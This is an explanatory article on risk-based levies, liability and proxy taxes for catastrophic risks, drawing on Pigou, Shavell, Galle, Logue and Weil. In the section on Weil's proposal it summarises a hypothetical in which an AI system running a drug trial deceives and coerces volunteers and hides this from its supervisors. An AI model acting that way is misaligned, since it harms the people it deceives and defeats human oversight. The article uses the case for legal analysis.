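# Risk-based levies on regulated activities when the risk cannot be measured

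## What does it mean to charge for risk rather than for harm?

A risk-based levy is a compulsory charge that varies with the risk an activity creates. Whoever carries out the activity pays it whether or not harm occurs. For example, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the US agency that insures bank deposits, charges a higher rate to banks that pose a greater risk to its insurance fund. Governments could in principle put similar charges on oil drillers, chemical plants or companies that build advanced AI. The idea comes from the economics of pollution, and it is hard to apply because someone has to quantify the risk before anything has gone wrong.

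### Externalities and expected harm

An externality is a cost that an activity imposes on people who are not party to it and that those responsible do not pay. The British economist Arthur Pigou wrote of "uncharged disservices" in *The Economics of Welfare*. One of his examples is factory smoke in a large town, which damages buildings and vegetables and makes residents spend more on washing clothes, cleaning rooms and lighting their houses. Another is a landowner who preserves game, causing rabbits to overrun the farm next door. The factory and its customers agree on a price for its goods without the residents, so the price leaves out the residents' losses and the factory makes more smoke than it would if it had to pay for those losses.

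Pigou proposed that the state tax activities that harm third parties. A Pigouvian tax, as economists now define it, equals the external harm caused by one more unit of the activity. If an extra tonne of smoke does $50 of harm to the neighbours, the tax is $50 a tonne. A factory that gains $80 from emitting the tonne will pay the tax and emit it, while one that gains only $30 will not. The state doesn't need to know what each factory gains, but it does need to know how much harm the smoke does. Pigou may have doubted that it could. According to the Knowledge Problem blog commentary *Pigou As Public Choice Economist, Not a Pigouvian*, he believed that politicians would miscalculate and gradually start writing loopholes for favoured interests.

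Smoke does its damage every day. An oil spill or a reactor accident does none in almost every year and an enormous amount in one, so a tax on such activities has to charge for expected harm: the sum, over possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its loss. Take an activity with a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion loss:

1/10,000 × $100 billion = $10 million a year

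The levy is therefore $10 million a year. An operator that ran the activity for fifty years would pay $500 million and would have about a 99.5 per cent chance of never causing the accident. The levy would still have been correct, because the operator exposed other people to the danger every year.

If the same activity also has a 1-in-100 yearly chance of a $10 million accident, that adds only $100,000 to the levy. This smaller accident is a hundred times as likely as the catastrophe but accounts for about 1 per cent of the levy. The rest is for the catastrophe, a kind of event that may never have happened.

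The charge can also include expected deaths if they are given a dollar value. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Addressing Catastrophic Risks*, value preventing one expected death at about $9 million, based on decisions in other domains. At that value, a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of killing 10,000 people, which is one expected death a year, would add about $9 million a year to the charge.

### Base, rate and payer

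The base of a levy is the quantity the state charges for, and the rate is the charge per unit of the base. The FDIC multiplies the two to get a bank's bill. Suppose a shipping company makes 1,000 tanker voyages a year, each with a 1-in-10-million chance of causing a $100 billion loss. If the base is voyages, the rate is $10,000, which is the expected loss per voyage, and the company's annual bill is $10 million. If it makes 100 fewer voyages, it saves $1 million.

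A levy's base determines which behaviour it discourages. Pigou pointed to two British charges on motorists, a petrol duty and a licence tax on cars, whose proceeds were spent on the roads that the cars wore out. He called this a very incomplete application of his principle. A flat licence tax costs the same for a car in daily use as for one that stays in the garage, so it discourages owning a car but not driving it. Petrol duty rises with driving, but it does not depend on the state of the road.

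Petrol here is a proxy, a measurable quantity that the state charges for in place of the thing it cares about. Any levy on the risk of a rare catastrophe will need a proxy, since the probability cannot be measured directly. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) require that officials be able to verify the base of a corrective tax from records or reports, and that the payer still be able to reduce it. The tax cannot change the payer's behaviour if the payer cannot reduce the base.

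The law also has to name who pays the levy. That party may not bear all of the cost, because a company can raise its prices and recover part of the levy from its customers. Faivre and Cen point out that this can serve the purpose of a corrective tax, since people buy less of a product when its price rises. Who bears the cost matters less than who can reduce the danger. A tanker owner can do so by training the crew, but a motorist who pays slightly more for fuel cannot.

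### How a levy differs from other charges

Several familiar payments resemble a risk-based levy, and some real charges mix two or three of them.

- Damages come after the harm. A court orders the injurer to pay for the loss that happened, so nobody needs to estimate the chance of it beforehand. Pigou listed among his examples a provision of the British National Insurance Act that shifted the cost of unusually high sickness in a district onto employers, local authorities or water companies whose neglect had caused it. In the terms used here that is liability, a legal duty to pay for harm after it has occurred.
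- A fine punishes the breaking of a rule. The teaching page Living Economics' *Prices and Sanctions?* defines a sanction as a punishment for doing what is forbidden and a price as the cost of doing what is permitted. Its examples are the fine for drunk driving, which most people see as a sanction, and the parking ticket, which many treat as the price of a convenience. A levy is a price, and whoever pays it has broken no rule. Faivre and Cen count this as a possible weakness, because a firm may take the payment as a moral licence to carry on.
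- An insurance premium buys cover. The insurer promises to pay claims, and it sets its premiums to meet its losses, its capital costs and its administration. A levy need not promise anything to anyone. The treasury could spend the money on schools, and the payer's incentive to reduce the risk would be the same.
- A cost-recovery fee pays for the regulator. American tobacco companies pay user fees that support their regulation by the Food and Drug Administration. If cigarettes became twice as deadly, such fees would have no reason to double unless the agency's costs did.
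- A tax may exist only to raise money or to redistribute it, as with many proposals to tax the profits of AI companies. Its rate then has no need to follow the harm.

Viscusi and Zeckhauser propose combining damages with a levy. A deepwater driller, for instance, would pay for all the damage it causes, up to the limit of its assets and insurance, and would also pay in advance a "risk tax" equal to the expected damage above that limit. If the operator in the earlier example could cover $20 billion of the $100 billion, its risk tax would be 1/10,000 of the remaining $80 billion, or $8 million a year.

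Bank deposit insurance is a different kind of mixture, part insurance premium and part risk-based levy. It is a premium because the FDIC uses its fund to pay claims when a bank fails. It is also a risk-based levy because the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking* defines a "risk-based assessment system" through three factors: the probability that the insurance fund will incur a loss on the bank, the likely amount of that loss, and the revenue needs of the fund. Multiplying the probability by the amount gives the expected harm to the fund, which may be much less than what a bank failure costs everyone else. The fund's revenue needs depend on how full it is, which an individual bank can do little about. The FDIC says it sets the overall level of rates to meet its goals for the fund and varies each bank's rate according to risk. A bank can therefore tell from its bill whether the agency considers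 it riskier than another bank, but cannot conclude that the bill equals the harm it is expected to cause.

### Why a risk may resist measurement

Sometimes nobody knows the level of expected harm. Suppose a shop sells a new kind of electric-scooter battery, and 1,000 households charge one in the hallway for a year without a fire. The yearly chance of a fire in each household might be zero, or it might be 3 in 1,000, which would still produce a year without fires about one time in twenty. Ruling out a chance above 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence takes around 30,000 household-years without a fire. Households using a popular battery will accumulate that many within months, but an industry of ten firms would need 3,000 years to accumulate as many firm-years.

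Viscusi and Zeckhauser argue that catastrophes are too rare to provide much experience to estimate from. They add that the size of the loss is as hard to foresee as its probability, because catastrophes have "fat-tailed" distributions, in which extreme cases are far more common than a bell curve would predict. The *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 257,000 barrels of oil in 1989, and the Deepwater Horizon well spilled 4.9 million in 2010. An official who set a levy per barrel in 2009 using the *Valdez* as the worst case for American waters would have underestimated the worst case by a factor of nearly twenty.

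In other cases the average risk is well known, but the differences between actors are not. Car insurers can predict fairly well how many crashes a large group of similar drivers will have, but they cannot easily see which of two drivers of the same age, in the same model of car, reads messages at the wheel. Both drivers pay the average, which is too much for one and too little for the other. *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (Shavell, 2010) gives industrial examples. The expected harm from an oil tanker depends on its hull strength and on how much fishing and tourism a spill would ruin, and the expected harm from a crane depends on its condition and on who walks beneath it. Shavell assumes that a tax could not practicably account for all such variables. Firms often do know them. Viscusi and Zeckhauser argue that a company generally understands its own risks and precautions better than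 its regulator does, and that regulators in the United States pay too little to hire equally skilled engineers.

A measure can also change when the risk does not. A household may fit a burglar alarm to get a discount on its home insurance and then never switch it on. The insurer may have based the discount on good data showing that homes with alarms had fewer burglaries, but that data came from people who wanted an alarm, and the discount also attracted people who only wanted to pay less. Faivre and Cen see the same danger in tax relief for AI systems that do well on safety benchmarks, which are standard tests. Firms may pass the tests while changing little about the underlying risk. They are equally wary of thresholds, the values of a measure at which a duty or charge begins or jumps. If the tax starts at a certain model size, developers may restructure to stay just under it.

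These problems need different remedies. More years of data would settle the question of the battery but would not help with the unused alarm. Closer observation might catch the driver with the phone. A higher charge makes the alarm problem worse, because a bigger discount gives people more reason to fake qualifying for it.

Advanced AI has all of these problems at once. People fear catastrophes such as loss of control over AI systems and the use of AI to develop biological weapons, but there is no record of such events from which to estimate their frequency. Faivre and Cen call the capability, probability and expected harm "inherently speculative". Developers also differ in how well they guard their models and how carefully they handle them before release, and outsiders see little of either. Developers train the models that the tests examine, so they have some influence over the results.

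### What a levy has to achieve

A levy on risk works if it reduces the dangerous activity, increases precaution, or both. Shavell distinguishes the two. An oil company can ship less oil, or it can ship the same amount more safely by training the crew, hiring a pilot boat to guide the tanker in and out of port, or installing sonar. A tax on the amount of oil gives the company a reason to ship less but no reason to train the crew, because the tax is the same whether or not the crew is trained. In Shavell's model, companies under such a tax take no precautions. Real companies would take some, if only to protect their expensive tankers. For a levy to encourage precaution, the amount owed has to fall as precaution increases, so the state has to be able to observe the precaution or something that reliably accompanies it.

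In December 1990, an FDIC study recommended risk-based premiums to encourage precaution by giving banks a financial incentive to control their risk-taking. The agency also wanted to reduce the subsidy that safe banks were paying to risky ones. That second aim is about fairness, and a levy could achieve it without preventing any bank failures.

Revenue is poor evidence that a levy has worked, because a levy that changes nobody's behavior may raise more than one that does. Faivre and Cen list the responses that would serve a corrective purpose: the firm does less of the taxed activity, switches to something less harmful, or raises its prices so that customers buy less. The firm may also move abroad or restructure on paper, which shrinks the tax base but leaves the danger in place.

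Viscusi and Zeckhauser want to reduce risks to the efficient level, the point at which further safety would cost more than it is worth. This does not necessarily mean ending the dangerous activity. By their reasoning, a firm whose activity is worth $50 million a year, and still carries $10 million of expected harm after every worthwhile precaution, should pay the $10 million and continue. If an evaluator finds such a firm carrying on as before, that does not show that the levy has failed.

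Evidence that a levy has reduced the risk of a catastrophe has to come from how much of the activity firms undertake and what precautions they take, because counting catastrophes cannot show it. Viscusi and Zeckhauser imagine that counter-terrorism measures had cut the chance of another attack like that of September 11, 2001 from 10 per cent to 5 per cent over the following decade. That would have been a major accomplishment, but nobody could have known of it. A levy that halved a yearly risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000 would be even harder to credit with the reduction, because at either level of risk the next century would most likely pass without a catastrophe.

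## Why not simply make those responsible pay when harm occurs?

Under liability, the state does not have to estimate a risk in advance. The owner of an oil tanker has a reason to estimate it instead, because the owner expects to pay for any spill. If those responsible always paid in full for the harm they caused, governments would have little need for risk-based levies.

Many injurers do not pay in full. Victims may be unable to trace a harm to its source, or each may lose too little to justify a lawsuit. The injurer may also run out of money. Shavell compares a tax that treats different injurers alike with a liability system in which some injurers avoid paying, and finds that the better choice depends mostly on how often injurers escape liability.

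### One tax for firms that differ

In Shavell's model, a firm gets a benefit b(x) from doing an amount x of a harmful activity, such as shipping oil. Each extra unit adds less benefit than the one before, and each unit causes expected harm y to other people. Some firms have a higher y than others, perhaps because their ships have weaker hulls, and the state cannot tell which ones. Society does best if each firm expands until the benefit of one more unit, b'(x), has fallen to the firm's own y.

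Suppose a firm ships x million barrels a year and b'(x) = 10 − x. The first barrels are then worth about $10 each to the firm, and the value of a further barrel falls by $1 with every million shipped. Half of the firms are safe and cause $2 of expected harm per barrel, while the other half are dangerous and cause $6. A safe firm should ship 8 million barrels, the point at which another barrel is worth $2, and a dangerous one should ship 4 million, where another barrel is worth $6.

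Now the state charges a tax of t dollars per barrel. It cannot vary t with y, so every firm ships the same amount, the x at which b'(x) = t. The best the state can do is set t equal to the mean of y, so that every firm ships the amount that would suit a firm of average danger. Here the mean is $4, so every firm ships 6 million barrels.

That is 2 million too many for a dangerous firm. Its barrels beyond the first 4 million do more harm than good, and the net harm rises from zero to $2 on the last barrel. It averages $1 over 2 million barrels, so society loses $2 million a year. A safe firm ships 2 million barrels too few, which costs society another $2 million in forgone benefits. In this example, the loss in millions of dollars is half the square of the error in millions of barrels. With no tax and no liability, every firm would ship 10 million barrels and the average loss would be $10 million,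 so even a crude tax removes four-fifths of the loss.

### Liability that some injurers escape

Let p be the probability that an injurer pays for the harm it causes. A firm then expects to pay py per barrel and ships 10 − py million barrels. If p is 0.5, the safe firms ship 9 million barrels and the dangerous ones 7 million. Both amounts are too high, but the dangerous firms ship less than the safe ones without the state having to find out which firms are dangerous.

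A firm's error under liability is (1 − p)y. The loss is half the squared error, which averages $10(1 − p)² million over the two kinds of firm. At p = 0.5 that is $2.5 million, a little worse than the tax. Liability does better than the tax when (1 − p)² is below 0.2, or p is above about 0.55.

Shavell proves that some such cut-off always exists, and that the tax does better than liability if firms are similar enough. If the two kinds of firm in the example cause $3 and $5 of harm per barrel instead of $2 and $6, the single tax is closer to the harm each causes, and liability does better only if p is above about 0.76. Shavell conjectures that a tax may suit air pollution, because a tonne of pollutant does about the same damage whoever emits it and victims struggle to prove where it came from. He expects liability to do better for oil spills and crane accidents, where the danger varies a lot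 between firms and firms can do much to reduce it.

The state can also combine a tax with liability. A firm then pays t + py per barrel, and the best tax is the average harm that liability leaves unpaid, which is 4(1 − p) in the example. At p = 0.5 the tax is $2. The safe firms pay $3 a barrel and ship 7 million, while the dangerous ones pay $5 and ship 5 million. Each kind of firm is 1 million barrels away from its ideal output, and the average loss falls to $0.5 million. For any p, the average loss is 2(1 − p)² million dollars.

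| Chance that the injurer pays (p) | Loss under the tax | Loss under liability | Loss under the best mix | Tax per barrel in the mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 1.8 | $3.80 |
| 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | $2.00 |
| 0.75 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | $1.00 |
| 0.90 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.02 | $0.40 |

*Average yearly loss per firm in the oil example, in millions of dollars.*

Shavell shows that in the best mix of tax and liability, injurers who lose in court pay for the whole harm, even if they have already paid the tax. If the state raises the share of damages that injurers pay and cuts the tax to compensate, dangerous firms pay more and safe firms pay less, so each firm's payments come closer to its own expected harm. In the example with p = 0.5, awarding only half the damages would raise the loss from $0.5 million to about $1.1 million, even with the tax reset to its new best level.

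### What happens to precaution

In a second version of the model, all firms are alike, and each chooses how much to spend on precautions, such as crew training or a pilot boat. Shavell writes e for the spending per unit of activity and y(e) for the expected harm that remains. The right amount of precaution minimizes the total, y(e) + e.

Under a tax of t per barrel, a firm's cost is t + e. Shavell assumes that the state cannot base the tax on e, perhaps because precautions are costly to verify or because the firm chooses them after it has paid. The firm therefore minimizes its cost by taking no precautions (e = 0). If the state sets t equal to y(0), the harm per barrel without precautions, the firm will ship the right amount of oil given the danger of its fleet, but the fleet will be more dangerous than it needs to be.

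Under liability the firm's cost is py(e) + e, and safety spending now saves it money. Suppose expected harm per barrel is 5 − 2√e dollars. Spending a dollar on precaution, which is the ideal amount, reduces that harm from $5 to $3. A firm that always pays for its accidents (p = 1) will spend the dollar. At p = 0.5 a firm spends 25 cents, which leaves $4 of harm, and at p = 0.05 it spends a quarter of a cent, which leaves $4.90.

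Adding a tax to liability does not lead the firm to take more precautions. In Shavell's best mix of the two, the tax equals (1 − p)y(e), the expected harm that liability misses. At p = 0.05 that is about $4.66 a barrel, so the firm faces almost the whole cost of the danger and ships less. It still spends a quarter of a cent on precautions, because being careful reduces its expected liability but not its tax.

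### When the loss is larger than the firm

Shavell leaves bankruptcy out of the model, so his p is only the chance that victims sue. But he notes that a firm without enough assets will also pay for less than the harm it causes. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof if its activity could cause more harm than its assets would cover.

Logue's *In Praise of (Some) Ex Post Regulation* gives the example of a product that has a 1-in-100,000 chance of exploding and doing $10 million of harm. A company with at least $10 million in assets will count $100 of expected liability for each unit it sells. A company with $2 million will count only $20, since it cannot lose more than it has. A tax of $100 a unit would work on both companies, because even the poorer one can pay $100. The judgment-proof problem is therefore much less serious for a levy than for liability.

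The same arithmetic gives an upper limit on p for a catastrophe. Suppose an activity can cause only one kind of accident, with a loss of $1 trillion, and the firm responsible is worth $50 billion. Even if the victims are certain to sue and win, they can collect at most $50 billion, so the firm's expected liability is at most 5 per cent of the expected harm, and p is at most 0.05. It may be lower, because much of a firm's market value comes from expected future profits, which a catastrophe could wipe out before any court gave judgment. For a catastrophe that destroyed the courts or killed everyone, p would be zero.

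In the oil example, when p = 0.05, liability alone leaves about $9 million of the $10 million loss. The best mix of liability and tax leaves $1.8 million, hardly better than the tax alone, with the tax set at 95 per cent of the mean expected harm.

Courts cannot close the gap by awarding higher damages. If victims of ordinary accidents sue only half the time, a court can in principle double the damages so the injurer pays the right amount on average. But Shavell notes that the larger award may exceed the injurer's assets. In the trillion-dollar case, the award is already twenty times the injurer's assets before any increase.

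The firm could easily afford a levy. If the chance of the accident is 1 in 10,000 a year, the expected harm is $100 million a year. Liability accounts for $5 million of that, and a levy would charge the other $95 million, much as in Viscusi and Zeckhauser's proposal for a risk tax on damage beyond what a driller can pay. But the size of the levy depends on the estimated chance. If the chance is really 1 in 1,000, the levy should be $950 million, and if it is 1 in 100,000, $9.5 million. For an accident that has never happened, nobody has a record from which to choose between these figures.

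The central difficulty with charging for catastrophic risk is that the state most needs to know y when the possible loss is far more than any firm could pay, which is also when y is hardest to estimate. Where injurers usually pay for the harm they do, the levy is small and an error in it matters little. Suppose officials in the oil example believe the mean harm is $8 a barrel when it is $4, and so set the tax that accompanies liability at twice its proper level. If injurers usually pay (p = 0.9), the mistake raises the average loss from $0.02 million to $0.1 million. If they rarely pay (p = 0.05), it raises the average loss from $1.8 million to $9 million, which is nearly as bad as having neither tax nor liability.

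Bankruptcy also removes any reward for limiting the size of a disaster. A Noema essay on AI liability describes a case in which an AI system kills a million people. Damages would bankrupt the company and exhaust any plausible insurance, so the company would have no financial reason to prevent further harm. A firm worth $50 billion may spend something to avoid a trillion-dollar accident, because its owners would lose their whole investment, but it gains nothing from a precaution that would only reduce the loss from $1 trillion to $200 billion.

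### Galle's case for charging in advance

Brian Galle, a law professor at Georgetown University, thinks other scholars have been too ready to recommend that governments wait for harm before acting. His paper *In Praise of Ex Ante Regulation* (2015) accepts that governments know more after harm occurs, but argues that the social cost of waiting is sometimes too high, especially when limited-liability firms cause the harm.

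Part of Galle's case is the judgment-proof problem. In an example reported by The Regulatory Review, a company with $10 million in assets has no reason to treat a $100 million penalty differently from an $11 million one, since either would probably put it out of business. Galle adds that penalties may fail to deter even a company that could pay them. Managers can take a risk this year, collect their bonuses and leave before any penalty arrives. Companies can also use the time between the harm and the penalty to lobby against the penalty. Some experts have argued that the bank HSBC escaped prosecution over alleged money laundering because the full penalty would have damaged the wider economy.

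Galle also thinks a tax set in advance can be less crude than the single rate in Shavell's model. He estimates that regulators can remove as much as 90 per cent of the inefficiency if they can sort harms into two or three rough categories and charge each its own rate. In the oil example, two rates of $2 and $6 would remove all of it if the state could tell the firms apart.

In a 2016 reply, Logue denies that scholars generally favour waiting for harm, and says that he and others have recommended it only under certain conditions. He accepts that the judgment-proof problem exists and that short-sighted managers are a serious limitation. To address managers' short-sightedness, he suggests compulsory liability insurance, since they cannot ignore a premium that is due now.

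Logue is less worried about lobbying. A government can set up a permanent scheme that pays victims automatically and charges the industry, as American states do for injured workers. Lawmakers then don't need to vote again after each accident, and the people who receive payments become a lobby of their own. Logue points out that workers' compensation and tort law, under which victims sue for damages, have both survived years of industry pressure. This is a good answer for frequent accidents, but it is weaker for a catastrophe that has never happened, because there are no past victims to defend the scheme and a government may want to rescue the firm afterwards if the economy depends on it.

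Logue warns that firms may misrepresent which category they belong in when there are multiple tax rates. The oil example supports his warning, because the two-rate tax does worse than a single rate of $4 a barrel if more than half of the dangerous firms pass as safe and pay $2. He adds that insurers already sort their customers into groups of similar risk and that competition pushes them to do it accurately. Liability also compensates victims, which a tax does not. When a court spends money working out exactly how much a victim has lost, it learns both what the victim should receive and what the injurer should pay.

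Logue concludes that making firms pay after harm occurs works best when they are solvent and free of serious bias, or carry full insurance. He would not rely on it for the owners of a small roadside hotel, who may have no idea how much a sprinkler system would reduce the danger to their guests. A large company that risks causing a trillion-dollar loss doesn't meet his conditions either, because it could not pay for the loss and would struggle to insure all of it.

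Liability also rests on the assumption that firms know their own y or can estimate it better than the government. That is plausible for a tanker owner but more doubtful for a developer of advanced AI, and developers' errors may not cancel out. Trout (2024) suggests in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that the most successful AI developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the risks, because the more worried ones hold back. If so, the firms with the most dangerous systems would respond least to the threat of damages.

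### Weil's punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has proposed a way to make liability work for catastrophes that no firm could pay for. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* argues that such catastrophes account for most of the expected harm from AI. Since nobody could collect damages afterwards, Weil wants courts to make firms pay earlier, when an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse. Courts would do this by awarding punitive damages on top of compensation for the victims' actual losses.

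His worked example appears in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). A company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system has trouble recruiting volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its human supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The court also finds that deploying the system created a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe that would have cost $1 trillion on average:

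0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Each of the hundred victims would receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000. The total is about $2 billion, which a large developer could pay.

Weil considers a levy on AI risk and rejects it, for reasons close to Shavell's. A tax suits climate change because a tonne of carbon dioxide adds a fairly well-known amount to the damage, and nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular tonne. He expects the opposite with AI, where it is hard to say how much a developer's decision adds to the risk, but victims will often be able to trace an accident to a particular system. He also wants strict liability, under which a developer pays even if it was not careless. Under a negligence rule, he argues, developers would only need to follow established safety practices, and nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems safe. Weil was still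 advancing the proposal in early 2026, when Harvard College (2026) advertised a talk by him on it.

American courts normally award punitive damages only against defendants who acted with malice or recklessness, which Weil expects to be hard to prove in most AI cases. They are also reluctant to award punitive damages many times larger than the compensation, and in his example they are 200 times larger. He thinks state courts have the power to change these rules, but would prefer legislation, because developers will change their behaviour only if they expect to be liable. Trout, in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), objects that the change would affect all of tort law and might violate the constitutional right to due process.

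Estimating the 0.2 per cent is harder, and the court needs much the same number that an official would need to set a levy. At 0.02 per cent the award would be $200 million, and at 2 per cent it would be $20 billion. Weil accepts that this is a formidable problem, but replies that every programme to reduce AI risk depends on some estimate of the risk, if only implicitly. A jury has an advantage over an official who has to guess before the system exists, because it makes its estimate after a real system has failed in a particular way and can hear experts from both sides. The jury would learn a lot from the trial about how the system deceived people, but much less about how often such deception would end in a trillion-dollar loss. Trout expects the awards to be ad hoc and to vary widely from case to case.

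The proposal also depends on accidents occurring that courts can punish. An award of $2 billion matches the risk only if every such deployment leads to a lawsuit. If one in ten does, the award has to be $20 billion for the developer to pay $2 billion on average. If fewer than one in twenty-five does, the award has to exceed $50 billion, which a firm worth $50 billion could not pay, so it is judgment-proof again. Weil concedes that his approach works badly if these "warning shots" are unlikely, although he sees no strong reason to think they are.

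Developers might also make the warning shots rarer without making catastrophe any less likely. For example, a company could keep its AI systems away from patients but still use equally deceptive systems in its own laboratories. In the comments under the online post *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a defender of the proposal admits to a "potential Goodhart problem". Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it. The defender answers that punitive damages should be heaviest for accidents that companies can prevent only by also reducing the catastrophic risk. Courts would then have to judge how closely such accidents are connected to that risk, and Trout doubts that they will find many small accidents that are good indicators of uninsurable ones.

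Even a perfect version of the scheme would miss some harms. Weil gives the example of Meta publishing a model from which Chinese laboratories learn enough to approach the frontier. Under pressure from this competition, OpenAI takes less care and releases a system that does damage. Meta contributed to the danger, but no court would plausibly hold it liable. Weil suggests that some direct regulation of openly released models may therefore be necessary.

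Trout's last objection is that developers may learn the wrong lesson from the awards. A company that sees a rival lose $2 billion over a clinical trial may decide to hire better lawyers. He would rather charge developers a fee before each training run, based on experts' estimates of the risk, so that they can see in advance which dangers they are paying for.

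## What is lost when a levy charges for a proxy?

Shavell's single tax charges every oil shipper the same amount per barrel, however dangerous its ships are. A state that can observe something about each firm, such as the age of its tankers, can charge more where it expects more harm. How much this improves on the single tax depends on how closely a tanker's age tracks its expected harm, and economists have found a way to quantify this.

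### Scoring a proxy

The method comes from Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues (2020), in *The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies*. It starts with the proxy value and the true harm per unit for each firm or product. A linear regression then finds the straight line that predicts harm from the proxy with the smallest sum of squared errors. The levy on each firm is the harm that the line predicts for it.

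The R-squared of a regression is the share of the variation in harm that the line accounts for. It is 1 if every firm lies exactly on the line and 0 if the proxy does not help tell firms apart. Under certain assumptions, it is also the share of the attainable welfare gain that a levy on the proxy achieves. This is because the loss is half the square of the error, as in the oil example, so the line with the smallest squared errors is also the levy with the smallest loss.

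The gain in question runs from a flat levy, set at the average harm, to a perfect levy that charges each firm for its own harm. Since a perfect levy leaves no loss,

R² = (loss under the flat levy − loss under the proxy levy) ÷ loss under the flat levy

Suppose four firms have the same demand as the oil shippers, so a firm facing a levy of t dollars carries out 10 − t units of the activity. Their proxy values are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and their true harms per unit are $2, $1, $9 and $4. The best straight-line levy based on the proxy is 0.5 + 1.4 × proxy, in dollars.

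| Firm | Proxy value | True harm per unit | Proxy levy | Loss under a flat levy of $4 | Loss under the proxy levy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | $2 | $1.90 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| B | 2 | $1 | $3.30 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| C | 3 | $9 | $4.70 | 12.5 | 9.2 |
| D | 4 | $4 | $6.10 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| All four | | | | 19.0 | 14.1 |

*Losses in dollars. The last column does not add up exactly because of rounding.*

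The proxy levy reduces the loss by 4.9 out of 19, so R-squared is 0.26 and the proxy achieves about a quarter of the gain. Firm C, by far the most dangerous, pays less than firm D, which does less than half as much harm per unit. Firm D's levy is further from its true harm than it was under the flat levy, which happened to match that harm exactly.

A levy can still be worthwhile when R-squared is low. With no levy, the four firms would each carry out 10 units and the loss would be $51. The flat levy removes $32 of that loss, and the proxy removes another $4.90. Most of the benefit in this example comes from getting the average right, while R-squared measures only what the state gains by telling firms apart.

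### When the score can be trusted

In the 2018 working-paper version, Jacobsen and colleagues list the conditions required for R-squared to have this meaning. The market must be competitive, and the externality must be the only thing wrong with it. The harm done by each unit must not change when the levy does. Demand must be linear over the relevant range of prices, so that each extra dollar of levy reduces purchases by the same amount. The errors in the levy must also be unrelated to how strongly buyers respond to prices and how readily they switch between products.

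The regression has to give more weight to products that respond more strongly. Switching between products is harder to deal with. Suppose firms C and D sell to the same customers. The levy makes D's product more expensive relative to C's, and every customer who moves from D to C adds $5 of harm. Jacobsen and colleagues show that R-squared overstates how well the levy works when products with similar proxy values are close substitutes, because the levy hardly affects the choice between them. It understates how well the levy works when the levy mischarges close substitutes in the same way, because customers then have little reason to switch between them.

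One application of the method is to American fuel-economy rules, which rest on a laboratory test from the 1970s. The Environmental Protection Agency introduced a more realistic test in 2008 but kept the old ratings for the rules. Switching tests changed the estimated lifetime fuel bill by $1,700 for the average car in a sample of a few hundred. Even so, the old ratings predict the new ones with an R-squared above 0.97. The old test overstated the fuel economy of nearly every car, and a regulator who knows that can correct for it.

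The same kind of rating is a much worse proxy for the carbon dioxide that a car emits over its life, because some models last for far more miles than others and the rating takes no account of this. R-squared falls to 0.29. How well a proxy works therefore depends on the harm it stands in for. A rating that is nearly perfect for fuel per mile misses about 70 per cent of the gain when the harm is lifetime emissions.

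To compute any of this, the analyst needs estimates of true harm, but they don't have to be exact. Random errors in the estimates lower the measured R-squared without biasing the fitted line, and Jacobsen and colleagues give a correction. If half the variation in the estimates is noise, a measured R-squared of 0.26 corresponds to a true one of 0.52.

An error that all the estimates share is more dangerous because R-squared does not reveal it. Suppose officials estimate the harm from each of the four firms at a tenth of its true value. R-squared is still 0.26, but the levies are between 19 and 61 cents and the loss is $44, not far below the $51 with no levy. Such errors are likely for a catastrophe that has never happened, since every estimate may rest on the same guess about its probability. Officials could still compare proxies by how well each predicts experts' estimates, but the comparison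 would be no more reliable than those estimates.

### Paying for what can be counted

So far, the four firms could change only how much of the activity they did. Real firms can also change their proxy values, and the cheapest way to do so may leave the danger unchanged or increase it.

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained part of the problem in a 1991 paper on employment contracts. In their model, an employee divides effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Because time and attention are limited, effort on one task makes effort on the others harder. If the employer pays more for the measured tasks, the employee shifts effort to them from the others. A familiar example is a teacher on performance pay who drills pupils for the test and spends less time encouraging their curiosity.

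The same thing can happen with precautions. Suppose a chemical plant divides its engineers' time between inspecting valves, which the regulator can count, and looking for faults that nobody has thought of, which it cannot. Each unit of either kind of work saves the plant itself $3,000 in breakdowns. For m units of inspection and u units of fault-finding, the cost in thousands of dollars is

(m² + u² + mu)/2

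The mu term is there because the two jobs compete for the same engineers. Without any levy, the plant does 2 units of each.

The regulator then introduces a levy and reduces it by $1,500 for each unit of inspection. Inspection doubles to 4 units and fault-finding falls to 1 unit. With a reduction of $3,000 per unit, inspection rises to 6 units and fault-finding stops. Because the regulator records only inspection, the plant would appear three times as careful as it was before the levy.

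The rebate adds two units of inspection for every unit of fault-finding it displaces. It therefore leaves people living nearby worse off if a unit of fault-finding prevents more than twice as much harm to them as a unit of inspection. The best rebate in this example equals the harm to others that a unit of inspection prevents, minus half the harm that a unit of fault-finding prevents. If a unit of inspection prevents $2,000 of harm and a unit of fault-finding prevents $3,000, the rebate should be $500. A regulator who considered only inspections would set it at $2,000. If a unit of fault-finding prevents $4,000 or more, there should be no rebate.

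Holmström and Milgrom drew a similar conclusion for employers. When an important part of a job is hard to measure, it can be best to reward the measurable part only weakly, or to pay a fixed wage. That works only if employees will do some of the unmeasured work anyway, as the plant does because breakdowns cost it money. The argument also depends on more work on one task meaning less on the other. If engineers tend to notice unexpected faults while inspecting valves, a rebate for inspections will lead them to inspect more valves and notice more faults.

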